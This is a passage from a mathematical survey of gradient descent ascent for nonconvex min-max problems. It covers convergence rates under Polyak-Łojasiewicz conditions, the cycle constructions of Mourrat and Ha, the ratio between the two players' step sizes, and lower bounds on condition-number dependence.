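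The factor κ disappears from the gradient error. Let C be the amount by which the maximising player could still raise the auxiliary function's minimum over x. If x is the best response to the current y, strong convexity gives (L/2)‖x − x̂‖² ≤ C, so the squared error in the envelope's gradient is at most 8LC, compared with 2κLB in ordinary GDA. In both methods, an ascent step reduces the maximising player's gap by a fraction of order 1/κ. The slow variable can therefore take steps of order 1/(κL) instead of 1/(κ²L), and the number of steps falls to order κLΔ/ε².

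The theorem sets η_x = 1/(3L), η_y = 1/(144L) and β = 1/(230,400κ), so x has a larger step size than y, and only the anchor's rate β shrinks as κ grows. The algorithm first finds a pair with ‖∇_x f‖ ≤ ε and ‖∇_y f‖ ≤ ε/√κ. A further O(κ log κ) steps on one auxiliary problem turn this pair into a point where ‖∇Φ‖ = O(ε).

The next table leaves out logarithms and sets all constants other than κ and ε to 1:

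| Method | Condition in y | Order of gradient steps | With κ = 100, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step GDA | PL | κ²/ε² | 10⁸ |
| GDA with two step sizes | PL | κ²/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Smoothed-AGDA | PL | κ/ε² | 10⁶ |
| GDA with two step sizes | concave, Y bounded | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² |
| Best nested-loop methods | concave, Y bounded | 1/ε³ | 10⁶ |

The hidden constants for Smoothed-AGDA are large, and Yang, Orvieto and colleagues did not use the parameter values from the theorem in their experiments. They set β = 0.9 and trained a small GAN to imitate a one-dimensional normal distribution. Smoothed-AGDA was much faster than alternating GDA and competitive with the optimisers Adam and RMSprop. RMSprop did slightly better when the generator was a small neural network.

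### When Φ itself satisfies PL

A linear rate does not require PL in x for every y. As Guo, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast Objective & Duality Gap Convergence for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Problems*, the proof of Yang, Kiyavash and He still works if Φ alone satisfies PL. With a constant μ_Φ for Φ, the inequality for V_t above gives

V_{t+1} ≤ (1 − μ_Φ/(36κ²L))V_t.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two conditions with f(x, y) = xy − y²/2 − x²/4. For fixed y, f has no minimum over x, yet its x-gradient is zero at x = 2y, so PL in x fails. But the outer function is Φ(x) = x²/4, which satisfies PL with μ_Φ = ½. Since L is about 1.78 and μ_y = 1, the bound guarantees that V falls by a factor of 1,000 within about 2,800 steps. Simultaneous GDA with the same step sizes takes only about 700.

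The iterates converge to the origin, which is a global minimax point but not a saddle point. Because f is unbounded below in x, the duality gap (the total the two players could gain by each changing only their own variable) is infinite at every iterate, even as V goes to zero. To bound this gap, Guo and colleagues assume PL in x for every y.

Their main application is training a classifier to maximise the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. In the min-max form of this problem, y is a single number and f contains the term −p(1 − p)y², where p is the fraction of positive examples, so μ_y = 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 for balanced data but about 0.02 when 1% of the examples are positive.

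For very wide networks, Guo and colleagues prove that Φ is likely to satisfy PL up to a small error near the random initial weights. The linear rate then applies only while the iterates stay near those weights. It also requires f to be L-smooth, but their networks are not, because they use the ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero.

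## Do the two players need different step sizes?

The convergence proof under two-sided PL uses the ratio r = η_y/η_x = 18κ_y², so with κ_y = 100 the maximising player's step size is 180,000 times the other's. Many functions don't need such different step sizes. In the earlier example f = ½u² + 4uy − y², equal step sizes of 1/6 made the iterates spiral outwards only because the steps were too large. Any equal step size below 1/9 converges, and with a step size of 1/18, V falls a thousandfold in about 60 steps. But in February 2026, Mourrat showed that two-sided PL does not guarantee convergence of the flow, the limit of small equal step sizes.

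### A cycle under two-sided PL

Mourrat constructs an infinitely differentiable function on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies two-sided PL and has only one stationary point, a saddle point at the origin. From an open set of starting points, the flow with equal speeds circles the saddle point periodically.

The construction begins with the curves that the flow should follow. Write f_x and f_y for the partial derivatives of f. The flow moves in the direction (−f_x, f_y), so it conserves a quantity E(x, y) if

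−E_x f_x + E_y f_y = 0.

This equation makes the gradient of f perpendicular to (−E_x, E_y), so the level lines of f run along that vector. Choosing E therefore fixes the level lines of f but not the values of f on them.

For E = x² + y² the level lines are those of xy, which violates PL. A tilted ellipse does no better. The quantity x² + 2bxy + y² belongs to the function (b/2)x² + xy + (b/2)y², which curves the same way in both variables, whereas PL needs an upward curve in x and a downward curve in y at the saddle point. Mourrat uses fourth powers:

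E = (x + αy)⁴ + (y − αx)⁴, with α = tan(π/8) ≈ 0.414.

The curves of constant E are rounded squares, tilted by 22.5 degrees. The derivative f_x is zero only on the line y = −γx, and f_y only on the line x = γy, where γ ≈ 0.253. So f has at most one stationary point in x for each fixed y, where it curves upwards, and at most one in y for each fixed x, where it curves downwards. On a bounded square this implies two-sided PL, because the curvature makes each partial derivative grow in proportion to the distance from its zero line near that line, and elsewhere its absolute value stays above a positive constant.

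Near the origin, Mourrat gradually changes the level lines into those of the quadratic (γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y², whose partial derivatives vanish on the same two lines. The quadratic's values on these lines then determine f everywhere else.

The function cannot be strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y everywhere inside the cycle, because that would make f_yy − f_xx negative throughout. The flow maps the region inside the cycle onto itself, so the region's area stays constant. Since the flow changes small areas at the rate f_yy − f_xx, this quantity must average zero over the region. It is −2γ, about −0.51, at the origin, so it must be positive somewhere else inside the cycle. PL allows this because, with the opponent's variable fixed, it determines the sign of the curvature only at a best response.

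Strong convexity in x alone does not prevent the cycle. Mourrat replaces f with F = e^(βf)/β for a large constant β. The gradient of F is the gradient of f times the positive factor e^(βf), so the flow follows the same closed curves at a different speed. The second derivative in x becomes

F_xx = (f_xx + βf_x²)e^(βf).

f_xx is already positive where f_x = 0, and a large β makes the second term dominate elsewhere. So F is strongly convex in x and still satisfies PL in y.

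Mourrat concludes that the flow converges from every starting point in a small ball around the saddle point. PL gives f_xx > 0 and f_yy < 0 there. The matrix of the linearised flow has −f_xx and f_yy on its diagonal, and its off-diagonal entries are equal and opposite. Its symmetric part is therefore negative definite, so all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Analysing the saddle point alone would therefore miss the cycle.

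Mourrat's theorems cover only continuous time, and he leaves discrete steps to future work. For simultaneous GDA with equal step sizes, a short argument shows that the iterates never reach the origin if the steps are small. E is convex, and each step moves in a direction along which E does not change to first order, so no step can lower E and the iterates drift outwards, as they do on xy. Mourrat notes that the function extends to the whole plane and becomes quadratic again far out. Iterates can then leave the ring in which the flow conserves E, but small steps cannot take them back across it to the origin. This argument does not cover alternating GDA.

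Cycles also occur in a game between probability distributions. One player chooses a distribution p and the other a distribution q. The objective is the average payoff plus the negative entropy of p minus the negative entropy of q, which the first player minimises and the second maximises. On a torus, this objective always satisfies a version of two-sided PL because of the entropy terms. Wang and Chizat asked in 2024 whether the equal-speed flow always converges in this game, and Mourrat reports that he and Pillaud-Vivien have answered no.

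### Cycles when y moves faster

Stretching the y-axis turns Mourrat's example into one with unequal speeds. For any r ≥ 1, let

f_r(x, y) = f(x, y/√r).

Stretching y by a factor of √r, with r ≥ 1, leaves the second derivative in x unchanged, divides the mixed derivative by √r, and divides the second derivative in y by r, so the smoothness constant does not grow. The constant μ_x is unchanged. In y, the squared gradient is divided by r while the gap stays the same, so μ_y becomes μ_y/r. If y now moves r times as fast as x, the variable v = y/√r satisfies dv/dt = f_v(x, v), which is the original flow with equal speeds. The cycle therefore returns, and κ_y is at most a fixed multiple of r.

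Hence two-sided PL permits cycles at ratios of order κ_y. The convergence proof needs a ratio of order κ_y², so this leaves a gap.

In October 2026, Ha reached order κ_y² for functions with PL in y alone. Ha's basic game has a minimising variable u and maximising variables a and b, each with two coordinates. It starts from √2 u·a, on which the equal-speed flow circles for ever, as on xy. That function has no maximum over a. Subtracting ‖a‖² supplies one and makes the outer function ½‖u‖², but it also acts as friction. The flow then satisfies

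u″ + 2u′ + 2u = 0,

and each turn around the origin shrinks u by a factor of more than 500.

Ha restores the cycle by subtracting a further term:

g(u, a, b) = √2 u·a − ‖a‖² − ½‖R(a, b)‖².

The residual R equals b + ψ(a) near the cycle, for a suitable nonlinear function ψ. For every a, the maximising player can choose b so that R = 0. The residual therefore disappears from the maximum, and the outer function is still ½‖u‖². Ha also proves that g satisfies PL in (a, b). But b only moves towards a zero of R at finite speed, and a keeps moving that zero. Ha chooses ψ so that the force from the residual cancels the friction exactly on one orbit:

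u = (cos t, sin t), a = (sin t, −cos t)/√2, b = u/√2.

On this orbit the gradient of the outer function is u, but the minimising player follows the gradient √2a, which is perpendicular to u. The player therefore never moves in the direction that would lower its worst-case loss. The tracking gap stays at 5/4 because the maximising player's ascent closes it at rate 1, as PL allows, while the motion of u reopens it at the same rate.

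Unlike Mourrat's cycles, which form a continuous family, this orbit attracts nearby points exponentially. A discrete step of size h adds an error of order h² to a measure of the squared distance from the orbit, while the attraction reduces that measure by a fraction of order h. For small h the attraction outweighs the error, so both forms of GDA stay near the orbit.

The rescaled game is

f_r(x, a, b) = √r · g(x, a/√r, b/√r).

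The factor √r in front keeps the mixed derivatives the same size, while the second derivatives in the maximising variables and the PL constant shrink by a factor of √r. The factor doesn't enlarge the second derivative in x, which is zero because g is affine in u. Therefore κ_y is of order √r, and the ratio r at which the game cycles is of order κ_y². In Mourrat's function, the same factor would multiply f_xx by √r, so his example gives only a ratio of order κ_y.

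The resulting theorem covers both forms of GDA and every schedule of non-increasing step sizes fixed in advance. If r is below a certain constant times κ_y², there is a game with two x-variables and five y-variables on which every iterate satisfies

‖∇Φ(x_t)‖² ≥ cLΔ,

where c is a fixed constant and Δ bounds the initial gap Φ(x_0) − Φ*. The outer function of this game is a strongly convex quadratic, about the easiest function there is to minimise. The fifth y-variable deals with schedules that start with large steps. Ha shapes the game so that those steps leave x where it is and place y on the cycle just as the small steps begin. The game therefore depends on the schedule.

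This result answers a question that Cho and Yun raised in 2023, whether a ratio of order κ_y² is necessary, but it does not determine the constant. On the orbit, half the squared y-gradient is ½ and the tracking gap is 5/4, so the PL constant of g is at most 0.4. The mixed derivative makes L at least √2. The example therefore reaches ratios of at most 0.08κ_y², while the convergence proof requires a ratio of at least 18κ_y².

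### The same order under two-sided PL

Ha's game is affine in x, so for fixed y it usually has no minimum over x. It therefore does not satisfy two-sided PL, and the theorem by itself does not rule out smaller ratios for games that do. A small change to the game rules them out. Neither Ha nor Mourrat takes this step, but it follows from Ha's estimates.

Adding (c/2)‖x‖² to the rescaled game, with a small constant c that does not depend on r, makes the function c-strongly convex in x, so κ_x is bounded uniformly in r. The added term does not involve y, so the PL condition in y is unaffected. After undoing the scaling, the term becomes (c/(2√r))‖u‖² in the basic game, which is at most (c/2)‖u‖².

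Because the cycle is attracting, it has a neighbourhood whose boundary the flow crosses only inwards, at a speed above some fixed minimum. If c is small enough, the added term cannot reverse the flow's direction across the boundary, so points that start in the neighbourhood stay in it. They cannot converge to the saddle point, because ‖u‖ is at least ½ in the neighbourhood and the saddle point has u = 0. The same holds for both forms of GDA when η_y/√r is below a fixed threshold, a condition that η_y = 1/L meets once r is large enough.

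So even when the function is strongly convex in x and PL in y, with κ_x bounded, GDA can fail at step-size ratios up to a constant times κ_y². The ratio used to prove the linear rate has the right order in κ_y.

### Near a solution

Without a condition in x, the step-size ratio already matters close to a solution. For one variable per player, take

f(x, y) = −(a/2)x² + bxy − (μ/2)y², with a > 0 and b² > aμ.

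The outer function ½(b²/μ − a)x² has its minimum at 0. If y moves r times as fast as x, the flow's matrix has trace a − rμ and determinant r(b² − aμ) > 0, so the flow converges exactly when the trace is negative, that is, when r > a/μ. The earlier function −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 has a = μ = 1, so its flow spirals in for r > 1, circles for r = 1 and spirals out for r < 1. If b² is only just above aμ, then L is close to a + μ, and the threshold a/μ is close to κ_y − 1.

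*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) proves that r = κ_y is the exact threshold for local convergence when f is strongly concave in y and arbitrary in x. At r = 2κ_y, GDA needs nearly the same number of steps near the solution as gradient descent on Φ, although it never computes Φ or its gradient.

A more general result does not assume concavity in y away from the solution. A stationary point is a strict local minmax point if f has strictly negative curvature in y there and the outer function, with y kept near that point, has strictly positive curvature in x. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove that a non-degenerate stationary point is stable for all sufficiently large r if and only if it is a strict local minmax point. They also show how to compute the threshold for r from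 the second derivatives. If f itself also has strictly positive curvature in x, the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium and is stable at every ratio. Mourrat's local argument proves this last claim after y is rescaled by √r.

A large ratio can also prevent convergence to false solutions. The function x² + 2xy + y²/2 curves upwards in y, so y = 0 is the maximising player's worst response to x = 0. The flow still converges to the origin when r is below 2, and diverges when r is above 2. One-sided PL excludes such points, but a GAN's loss need not satisfy it. In experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CelebA, Fiez and Ratliff found that a larger learning rate for the discriminator could improve GAN training, and that the best ratio depended on how strongly they regularised the discriminator.

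The table gives the known ratios for small enough steps. Without a condition in x, the target is a stationary point of Φ.

| f in x | f in y | Ratio near a solution | Ratio from any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| strongly convex | strongly concave | any | any |
| strongly convex or PL | PL | any, if the saddle point is isolated | order κ_y² suffices and is necessary |
| no condition | strongly concave | above κ_y | order κ_y² suffices, order κ_y is necessary |
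| no condition | PL | above κ_y, at a strict local minmax point | order κ_y² suffices and is necessary |

### Ways round the cycle

The simplest remedy is to raise r to order κ_y², but κ_y is usually unknown, and increasing r at a fixed η_y slows x by the same factor. Smoothed-AGDA needs a separation of only order κ_y and slows only its anchor. Optimistic gradient methods, which correct each step with the previous gradient, are another remedy and matter most for Markov games.

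*Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao and Etesami, 2026) studies games in which each of n players minimises its own function f_i. Its n-sided PL condition requires each f_i to satisfy PL in player i's own variable, whatever the other players do. Stationary points are then exactly the Nash equilibria, as under two-sided PL. But the condition alone gives no convergence rate for the method in which a randomly chosen player takes a gradient step. When two players both minimise (x₁ + x₂)² + exp(−1/(x₁ − x₂)²), the method converges only sublinearly, even though each player's own problem is well-conditioned.

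Chao and Etesami therefore add an inequality that guarantees a linear rate. In a zero-sum game it has a simple form. Let m(y) be the minimum of f over x for fixed y, so that the duality gap is Φ(x) − m(y). The inequality requires, for some k < 1 and all x and y,

∇Φ·∇_x f + ∇m·∇_y f ≥ (1 − k)(‖∇_x f‖² + ‖∇_y f‖²).

The left side is the rate at which the equal-speed flow lowers the duality gap. By two-sided PL, the right side is at least 2μ(1 − k) times that gap, where μ is the smaller PL constant, so the gap decays exponentially. The inequality holds with k = 0 for the quadratic at the centre of Mourrat's function. It must fail somewhere on any cycle, since the gap cannot keep falling on a closed curve. With random steps of equal size, the theorem of Chao and Etesami gives convergence in about 4κ²/(1 − k)²·ln(1/ε) steps when κ = L/μ is large. The inequality is hard to check in advance because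 it involves both players' best responses.

Their other methods estimate those best responses with an inner loop of gradient descent and use them to correct each step's direction. The number of inner steps does not depend on the final accuracy. The corrected method converged faster than the plain one in their experiments on competing firms and linear control problems with several controllers.

**Descent on the gradient norm.** Another approach is to minimise

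H(x, y) = ½‖∇_x f‖² + ½‖∇_y f‖²

by gradient descent in both variables. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, call this Hamiltonian gradient descent. On xy, H is ½(x² + y²), and the method goes straight to the origin. Each step needs the product of the second-derivative matrix with a vector, which costs about as much as two gradients.

Hamiltonian gradient descent converges linearly if H satisfies PL. Abernethy and colleagues prove that H does so when f is strongly convex-concave, when f is linear in one variable and the matrix of mixed derivatives is well-conditioned, and when the mixed derivatives are large enough compared with the curvature in x and y. Two-sided PL for f does not imply PL for H. For example, f(x, y) = h(x) − y²/2 with h(z) = z² + 3 sin² z satisfies two-sided PL, but the slope of h has a local minimum of about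 1.54 at z ≈ 2.19, so H has a local minimum at x ≈ 2.19, y = 0. Hamiltonian gradient descent with small steps converges to that point from every x between about 0.96 and 4.10, while GDA converges to the saddle point from all of them. Hamiltonian gradient descent also takes the same steps for f and −f, so it does not distinguish minima from maxima.

Abernethy and colleagues note that the plain method has trouble training GANs. Consensus optimisation, which combines a GDA step with a gradient descent step on H, works better, and they prove that it converges at the same linear rate for some settings of its parameters.

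**Negative step sizes.** The schedule by which Shugart and Altschuler made GDA converge on xy is closely related. Write z = (x, y). In the first step of each pair, x moves forward and y backward, so both move against the gradient of f, to z − h∇f(z). In the second step, both move along the gradient at the new point. The two moves cancel except for the change in the gradient between the two points, and the net movement is

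−h²∇²f(z)∇f(z) + smaller terms = −h²∇H(z) + smaller terms.

Each pair of steps is thus approximately one step of Hamiltonian gradient descent with step size h², and exactly one if f is quadratic.

This schedule can fail on convex-concave functions with nonlinear gradients, so Shugart and Altschuler change it. In the second step only one player moves, chosen by a coin flip. If y moves, its forward and backward steps nearly cancel, while x has taken one full forward step. If x moves, the roles are reversed. Averaged over the coin flip, a pair of steps is approximately a GDA step of size h/2 plus a descent step on H of size h²/2, which is consensus optimisation without computing second derivatives. On smooth convex-concave functions, the best iterate then converges at a rate that matches the known bounds for the extragradient method.

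Treating the players differently provably helps even when f has the same curvature bounds in both variables. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities*, compare gradient methods that may use different coefficients for x and y with methods that must use the same ones. Allowing different coefficients makes the best method faster by a factor of about 1.3 on strongly convex-concave quadratics, and by a factor of about 2.6 without strong convexity and concavity.

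None of these guarantees for negative step sizes covers functions that satisfy only PL. Ha's theorem does not rule out such schedules, because it assumes a fixed ratio and non-negative step sizes that never increase.

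## What does the condition number control?

Two-sided PL gives two condition numbers, κ_x = L/μ_x and κ_y = L/μ_y. The GDA bound, of order κ_xκ_y²·log(1/ε), grows linearly in κ_x and quadratically in κ_y. If κ_x = 1,000 and κ_y = 10, then κ_xκ_y² is 100,000, and exchanging the two values raises it to ten million.

### Why the two numbers enter unequally

κ_x affects only the number of outer descent steps and places no limit on η_x.

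κ_y does limit η_x, and it does so twice. Because Φ can curve more sharply than f, even a minimising player who always knew the exact best response would need order κ_xκ_y steps. Waiting for an opponent that lags behind costs the second factor of κ_y.

Two-sided PL is symmetric between the players, so either one can take the smaller step size. Exchanging x and y and replacing f with −f leaves the saddle points unchanged and gives a bound of order κ_x²κ_y. The bound is smaller when the variable with the larger condition number takes the smaller step size. In the example above, this reduces the condition-number factor from ten million to 100,000. Chen and colleagues assume throughout that κ_x is the larger condition number. One-sided PL does not allow the exchange, because minimizing over x with y fixed may have no solution.

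### One player: κ against √κ

For minimisation, gradient descent needs order κ·log(1/ε) steps under PL. On strongly convex functions, Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum, needs only order √κ·log(1/ε). With κ = 100, the factor multiplying log(1/ε) is 10 instead of 100.

Yue and colleagues proved that PL functions do not allow this speed-up. In their hard function, a quadratic term couples each coordinate to its neighbours in a long chain, and a second term pulls each coordinate towards zero but has zero gradient at the starting value. A coordinate therefore stays put until a neighbour has moved, so each gradient evaluation lets at most one new coordinate move. The coordinates come in blocks of order κ, and each block contributes 49/64 as much to the gap as the block before it. Reducing the gap to ε times its initial value thus requires moving coordinates in order log(1/ε)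 blocks, which takes order κ log(1/ε) gradient evaluations. The number of variables grows with κ and with log(1/ε), so the bound concerns high-dimensional problems.

Noise widens the difference between strongly convex and PL functions. Suppose each gradient has a random error with variance σ², and the target is an expected gap of ε. For strongly convex functions, the noise adds order σ²/(με) gradient evaluations. For PL functions, the known bound for stochastic gradient descent is κ times larger. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (Masiha, Kiyavash and Thiran, 2026) proves that the extra κ is unavoidable, even for randomised methods. With L = 1, μ = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the noise term is 100 for strongly convex functions and 10,000 for PL functions.

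### Two players: removing one factor of κ_y

Chen and colleagues reduce κ_xκ_y² to κ_xκ_y, up to logarithms, with a method that works in stages. At each stage they fix u, the current value of x, and approximately solve the min-max problem for

f(x, y) + L‖x − u‖².

The solution becomes the next u. If x⁺ is the exact solution, then Φ(x⁺) + L‖x⁺ − u‖² ≤ Φ(u) and ∇Φ(x⁺) = 2L(u − x⁺). PL for Φ then gives

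L‖x⁺ − u‖² = ‖∇Φ(x⁺)‖²/(4L) ≥ (Φ(x⁺) − Φ*)/(2κ_x),

so each stage divides the outer gap by at least 1 + 1/(2κ_x). The number of stages is of order κ_x and does not depend on κ_y, because x⁺ comes from solving a problem and not from a gradient step that must be short where Φ curves sharply.

Each stage takes on the order of κ_y steps. The added term, as in Smoothed-AGDA, keeps the condition number in x at 3 or less, so GDA can treat x as the fast variable and y as the slow one. Multiplying the steps per stage by the number of stages gives a total of order κ_xκ_y. Chen and colleagues call the method accelerated, but their theorem sets the momentum parameter to zero. By the bound of Yue and colleagues, even nonzero momentum could not reduce the κ_x factor to √κ_x.

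With full gradients the improvement in the order holds whenever f satisfies two-sided PL. When f is an average of n functions and the solver is SPIDER-GDA, it depends on n:

- If √n is at most of order κ_y, the cost falls from √n·κ_xκ_y² to √n·κ_xκ_y. With n = 10,000 and both condition numbers equal to 100, this is a drop from 10⁸ to 10⁶.
- If √n lies between κ_y and κ_xκ_y, the cost is nκ_x. With n = 10,000 and both condition numbers equal to 10, this is 100,000, against 110,000 for the plain method.
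- If √n is larger than κ_xκ_y, the stages bring no gain.

With the constants from the earlier proof of the linear rate and the accuracy that Chen and colleagues require at each stage, the staged method with full gradients has a better guarantee than plain GDA only when κ_y exceeds about 1,000.

Smoothed-AGDA, which moves the centre of the quadratic a little at every step, has a rate of the same order. *LongTails* (Tyurin, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which uses AI agents to search for better convergence rates and the Lean proof checker to verify them, includes a rate of order κ_xκ_y for Smoothed-AGDA under two-sided PL. The order comes from the Moreau envelope of Φ, which satisfies PL with constant at least 2μ_x/3 if Φ satisfies PL with constant μ_x. The method takes approximate gradient steps of size order 1/(κ_yL) on the envelope, so each step removes a fraction of order 1/(κ_xκ_y) of the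 gap.

Much faster methods are possible when the objective is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. Wang and Li (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Convex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, give an algorithm that needs on the order of √(κ_xκ_y)·log(1/ε) gradients, up to logarithmic factors, when the coupling between x and y is as strong as L allows. They also cite a lower bound of the same order. If both condition numbers are 100, the condition-number factor is 100, compared with 10,000 for the best PL methods.

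Even on this class, GDA is slower. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) proves a tight bound of order κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy² steps for simultaneous GDA, up to logarithms. Here κ_xy = L_xy/√(μ_xμ_y) measures the coupling between x and y, and L_xy bounds the mixed derivatives. Alternating GDA is faster because its step count grows more slowly with κ_xy. If κ_xy is at most of order √κ_x + √κ_y, both forms need about as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. Bounds stated in κ_x and κ_y alone implicitly assume the strongest coupling that L permits.

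### Is κ_xκ_y² tight for GDA?

Chen and colleagues left open which rates are optimal under two-sided PL. For GDA with constant step sizes, we can mostly answer this question using the cycles from the previous section. Suppose that κ_x ≥ κ_y and that η_x and η_y must work for every function with the given L, μ_x and μ_y.

Both step sizes must be below 2/L, because otherwise GDA fails on a quadratic with curvature L. The ratio r = η_y/η_x cannot lie between 1 and a small constant times κ_y², because GDA then cycles on the modified version of Ha's game. For small r, this requires first multiplying the game by a small constant, which has the same effect as shortening the steps. Exchanging the players also rules out ratios between order 1/κ_x² and 1.

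If r is above order κ_y², then η_x is at most of order 1/(κ_y²L). On the function (μ_x/2)x² − (L/2)y², each step multiplies x by 1 − μ_xη_x, so GDA needs order κ_xκ_y²·log(1/ε) steps. If r is below order 1/κ_x², the same argument applied to y gives order κ_x²κ_y·log(1/ε) steps, which is at least as many.

κ_xκ_y² is the right order for GDA with constant step sizes when κ_x ≥ κ_y. With equal condition numbers it is κ³, which agrees with the conjecture of Yang, Kiyavash and He for alternating GDA. The argument depends on the modified version of Ha's game, so it needs a full proof before anyone relies on it.

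Much less is known about the best possible gradient method. A gradient method needs at least order κ_x·log(1/ε) steps on f(x, y) = h(x) − (L/2)‖y‖², where h is the hard function of Yue and colleagues. When both condition numbers are 100, the best achievable factor multiplying log(1/ε) could therefore be anywhere from roughly 100 to 10,000.

### When only the inner problem satisfies PL

With no condition on x, the goal is to find a point where ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ ε. Here κ again means κ_y, and every rate includes the factor LΔ/ε². This factor is multiplied by order κ² for GDA and order κ for Smoothed-AGDA. If f is strongly concave in y, methods that apply accelerated gradient steps to a sequence of auxiliary problems reduce the dependence to √κ, up to logarithmic factors, and matching lower bounds exist.

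Pan and Li (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization*, proved in August that no deterministic method that uses only the values and gradients of f can reach √κ under PL. Any such method needs order κLΔ/ε² evaluations in the worst case, so Smoothed-AGDA has the best possible order among these methods.

Their construction begins with a known hard function for minimisation, a chain of coordinates x_1, …, x_M with M of order LΔ/ε². Its gradient stays large until a method has reached x_M. Between each pair x_{i−1} and x_i, Pan and Li insert N variables y_1, …, y_N that belong to the maximising player. These variables act as a series of gates:

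1. At the start, all later variables are zero and have zero gradient.
2. Once x_{i−1} is large enough, the gradient in y_1 becomes nonzero.
3. Once y_1 is positive, the gradient in y_2 becomes nonzero, and so on up to y_N.
4. The gradient in x_i contains a factor that is zero until y_N is positive.

Each evaluation therefore uncovers at most one new variable, so a method needs at least M(N + 1) evaluations to reach the end of the chain. Maximising over y removes the inserted variables exactly, so Φ is still the original chain, and its gradient stays large until x_M moves.

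The bound depends on how long the inserted chain can be. The PL constant of a chain of length N falls only like 1/N while the smoothness constant stays bounded, so N can be of order κ. Under strong concavity, the corresponding delay can be only about √κ steps, because accelerated methods overcome it in about that many.

The argument so far covers methods that leave each variable unchanged until they receive a nonzero gradient in it. Other methods could move in a guessed direction. To cover these, Pan and Li add extra dimensions and, for any given deterministic method, rotate the function so that the guessed directions miss the hidden variables.

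The next table gives the dependence on the condition numbers with exact gradients, omitting constants and logarithms of κ. The first six rows also have a factor of log(1/ε), and the last three have a factor of LΔ/ε². The fourth column shows the values when every condition number is 100.

| Assumption | Method | Order in κ | At 100 | Rate from | Is this order necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
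| h strongly convex | accelerated gradient descent | √κ | 10 | classical | yes |
| h PL | gradient descent | κ | 100 | classical | yes, for every gradient method (Yue and colleagues) |
| f strongly convex-concave | the best known methods | √(κ_xκ_y) | 100 | Wang and Li | yes |
| f strongly convex-concave | simultaneous GDA | κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy² | 10,000 | *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* | yes, for this method |
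| f two-sided PL | GDA | κ_xκ_y² | 1,000,000 | Chen and colleagues | for constant step sizes, by the argument above |
| f two-sided PL | staged GDA, Smoothed-AGDA | κ_xκ_y | 10,000 | Chen and colleagues, Tyurin and colleagues | open; at least κ_x |
| f strongly concave in y | nested accelerated methods | √κ | 10 | earlier work that Pan and Li review | yes |
| f PL in y | Smoothed-AGDA | κ | 100 | Yang, Orvieto and colleagues | yes, for deterministic methods (Pan and Li) |
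| f PL in y | GDA | κ² | 10,000 | Lin and colleagues, extended to PL | yes, for a fixed ratio and non-increasing steps (Ha) |

The lower bounds apply to large κ, and the numbers at κ = 100 show only how the orders compare. In Pan and Li's proof, for example, the inserted chain has at most κ/640 variables, which is less than one at κ = 100, so the proof gives no lower bound there.

### How inner noise reaches x

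Gradient noise makes GDA's dependence on κ much worse. Ha's main theorem covers both forms of GDA with a fixed ratio r and non-increasing step sizes, when f satisfies PL in y. To bring the average of ‖∇Φ‖² down to ε², GDA needs order

κ²LΔ/ε² + κ⁴LΔσ²/ε⁴

steps in the worst case, and earlier upper bounds match this. Tuning r and the step sizes can't improve it. The second term is the larger one as soon as σ exceeds ε/κ. With κ = 100, noise a hundred times smaller than the target gradient already dominates.

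To see how noise in the y-updates disturbs x, take a single number x and two inner variables a and b, with

f = Lxa − (L/(2κ))[a² + (a + b + δ)²].

The shift δ represents the effect of one random error. It does not change the outer function, because the maximising player can cancel it by setting b = −κx − δ, so Φ(x) = Lκx²/2 for every δ. We start at x = a = b = 0, where x is already optimal.

The inner variables take time to cancel δ. Both a and b first decrease, and a returns to zero only as b approaches −δ. This takes a cumulative ascent time (number of steps times η_y) of order κ/L. While a is negative, the gradient in x is La, which pushes x away from zero. If x moves slowly, integrating this gradient until a returns to zero gives a displacement of κδ/r.

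The outer descent must then undo the displacement, which takes on the order of r/(κL) steps. With L = 1, η_y = 1, κ = 100 and r = 18κ² = 180,000, the error builds up over a few hundred steps, but descent on x takes 1,800 steps to shrink it by a factor of e. A larger r makes each displacement smaller but longer-lasting.

Ha's full construction has a separate copy of this game for each step, so each step's noise creates a new error while earlier ones are still fading. The PL condition allows an extra inner variable to turn noise of size σ into a shift δ of order √κ·η_yσ. Adding up the errors gives an average squared outer gradient of order κ⁴Lσ²η_y/r.

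Smaller steps in x would reduce this, but then x makes less progress. Ha adds a long, gentle slope in another coordinate, along which x can travel only a distance proportional to Tη_y/r in T steps. On this slope the squared gradient stays at order rΔ/(η_yT). One of the two quantities is at least the square root of their product, which is

√(κ⁴LΔσ²/T).

Both r and η_y have cancelled. Making this smaller than ε² requires T of order κ⁴LΔσ²/ε⁴.

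Smoothed-AGDA has a noise term of only κ²LΔσ²/ε⁴, up to logarithms. Momentum methods improve 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³ when each sample's gradient is smooth, and Ha's lower bound does not apply to them.

For functions that are strongly concave in y, Zhou (2026), in *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, proved in September that the noise term must grow at least linearly in κ. The previous lower bound had κ^(1/3). Together with the known bound for exact gradients, the total is at least of order

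LΔ(√κ/ε² + κσ²/ε⁴)

for methods that never move a variable before seeing a nonzero gradient in it.

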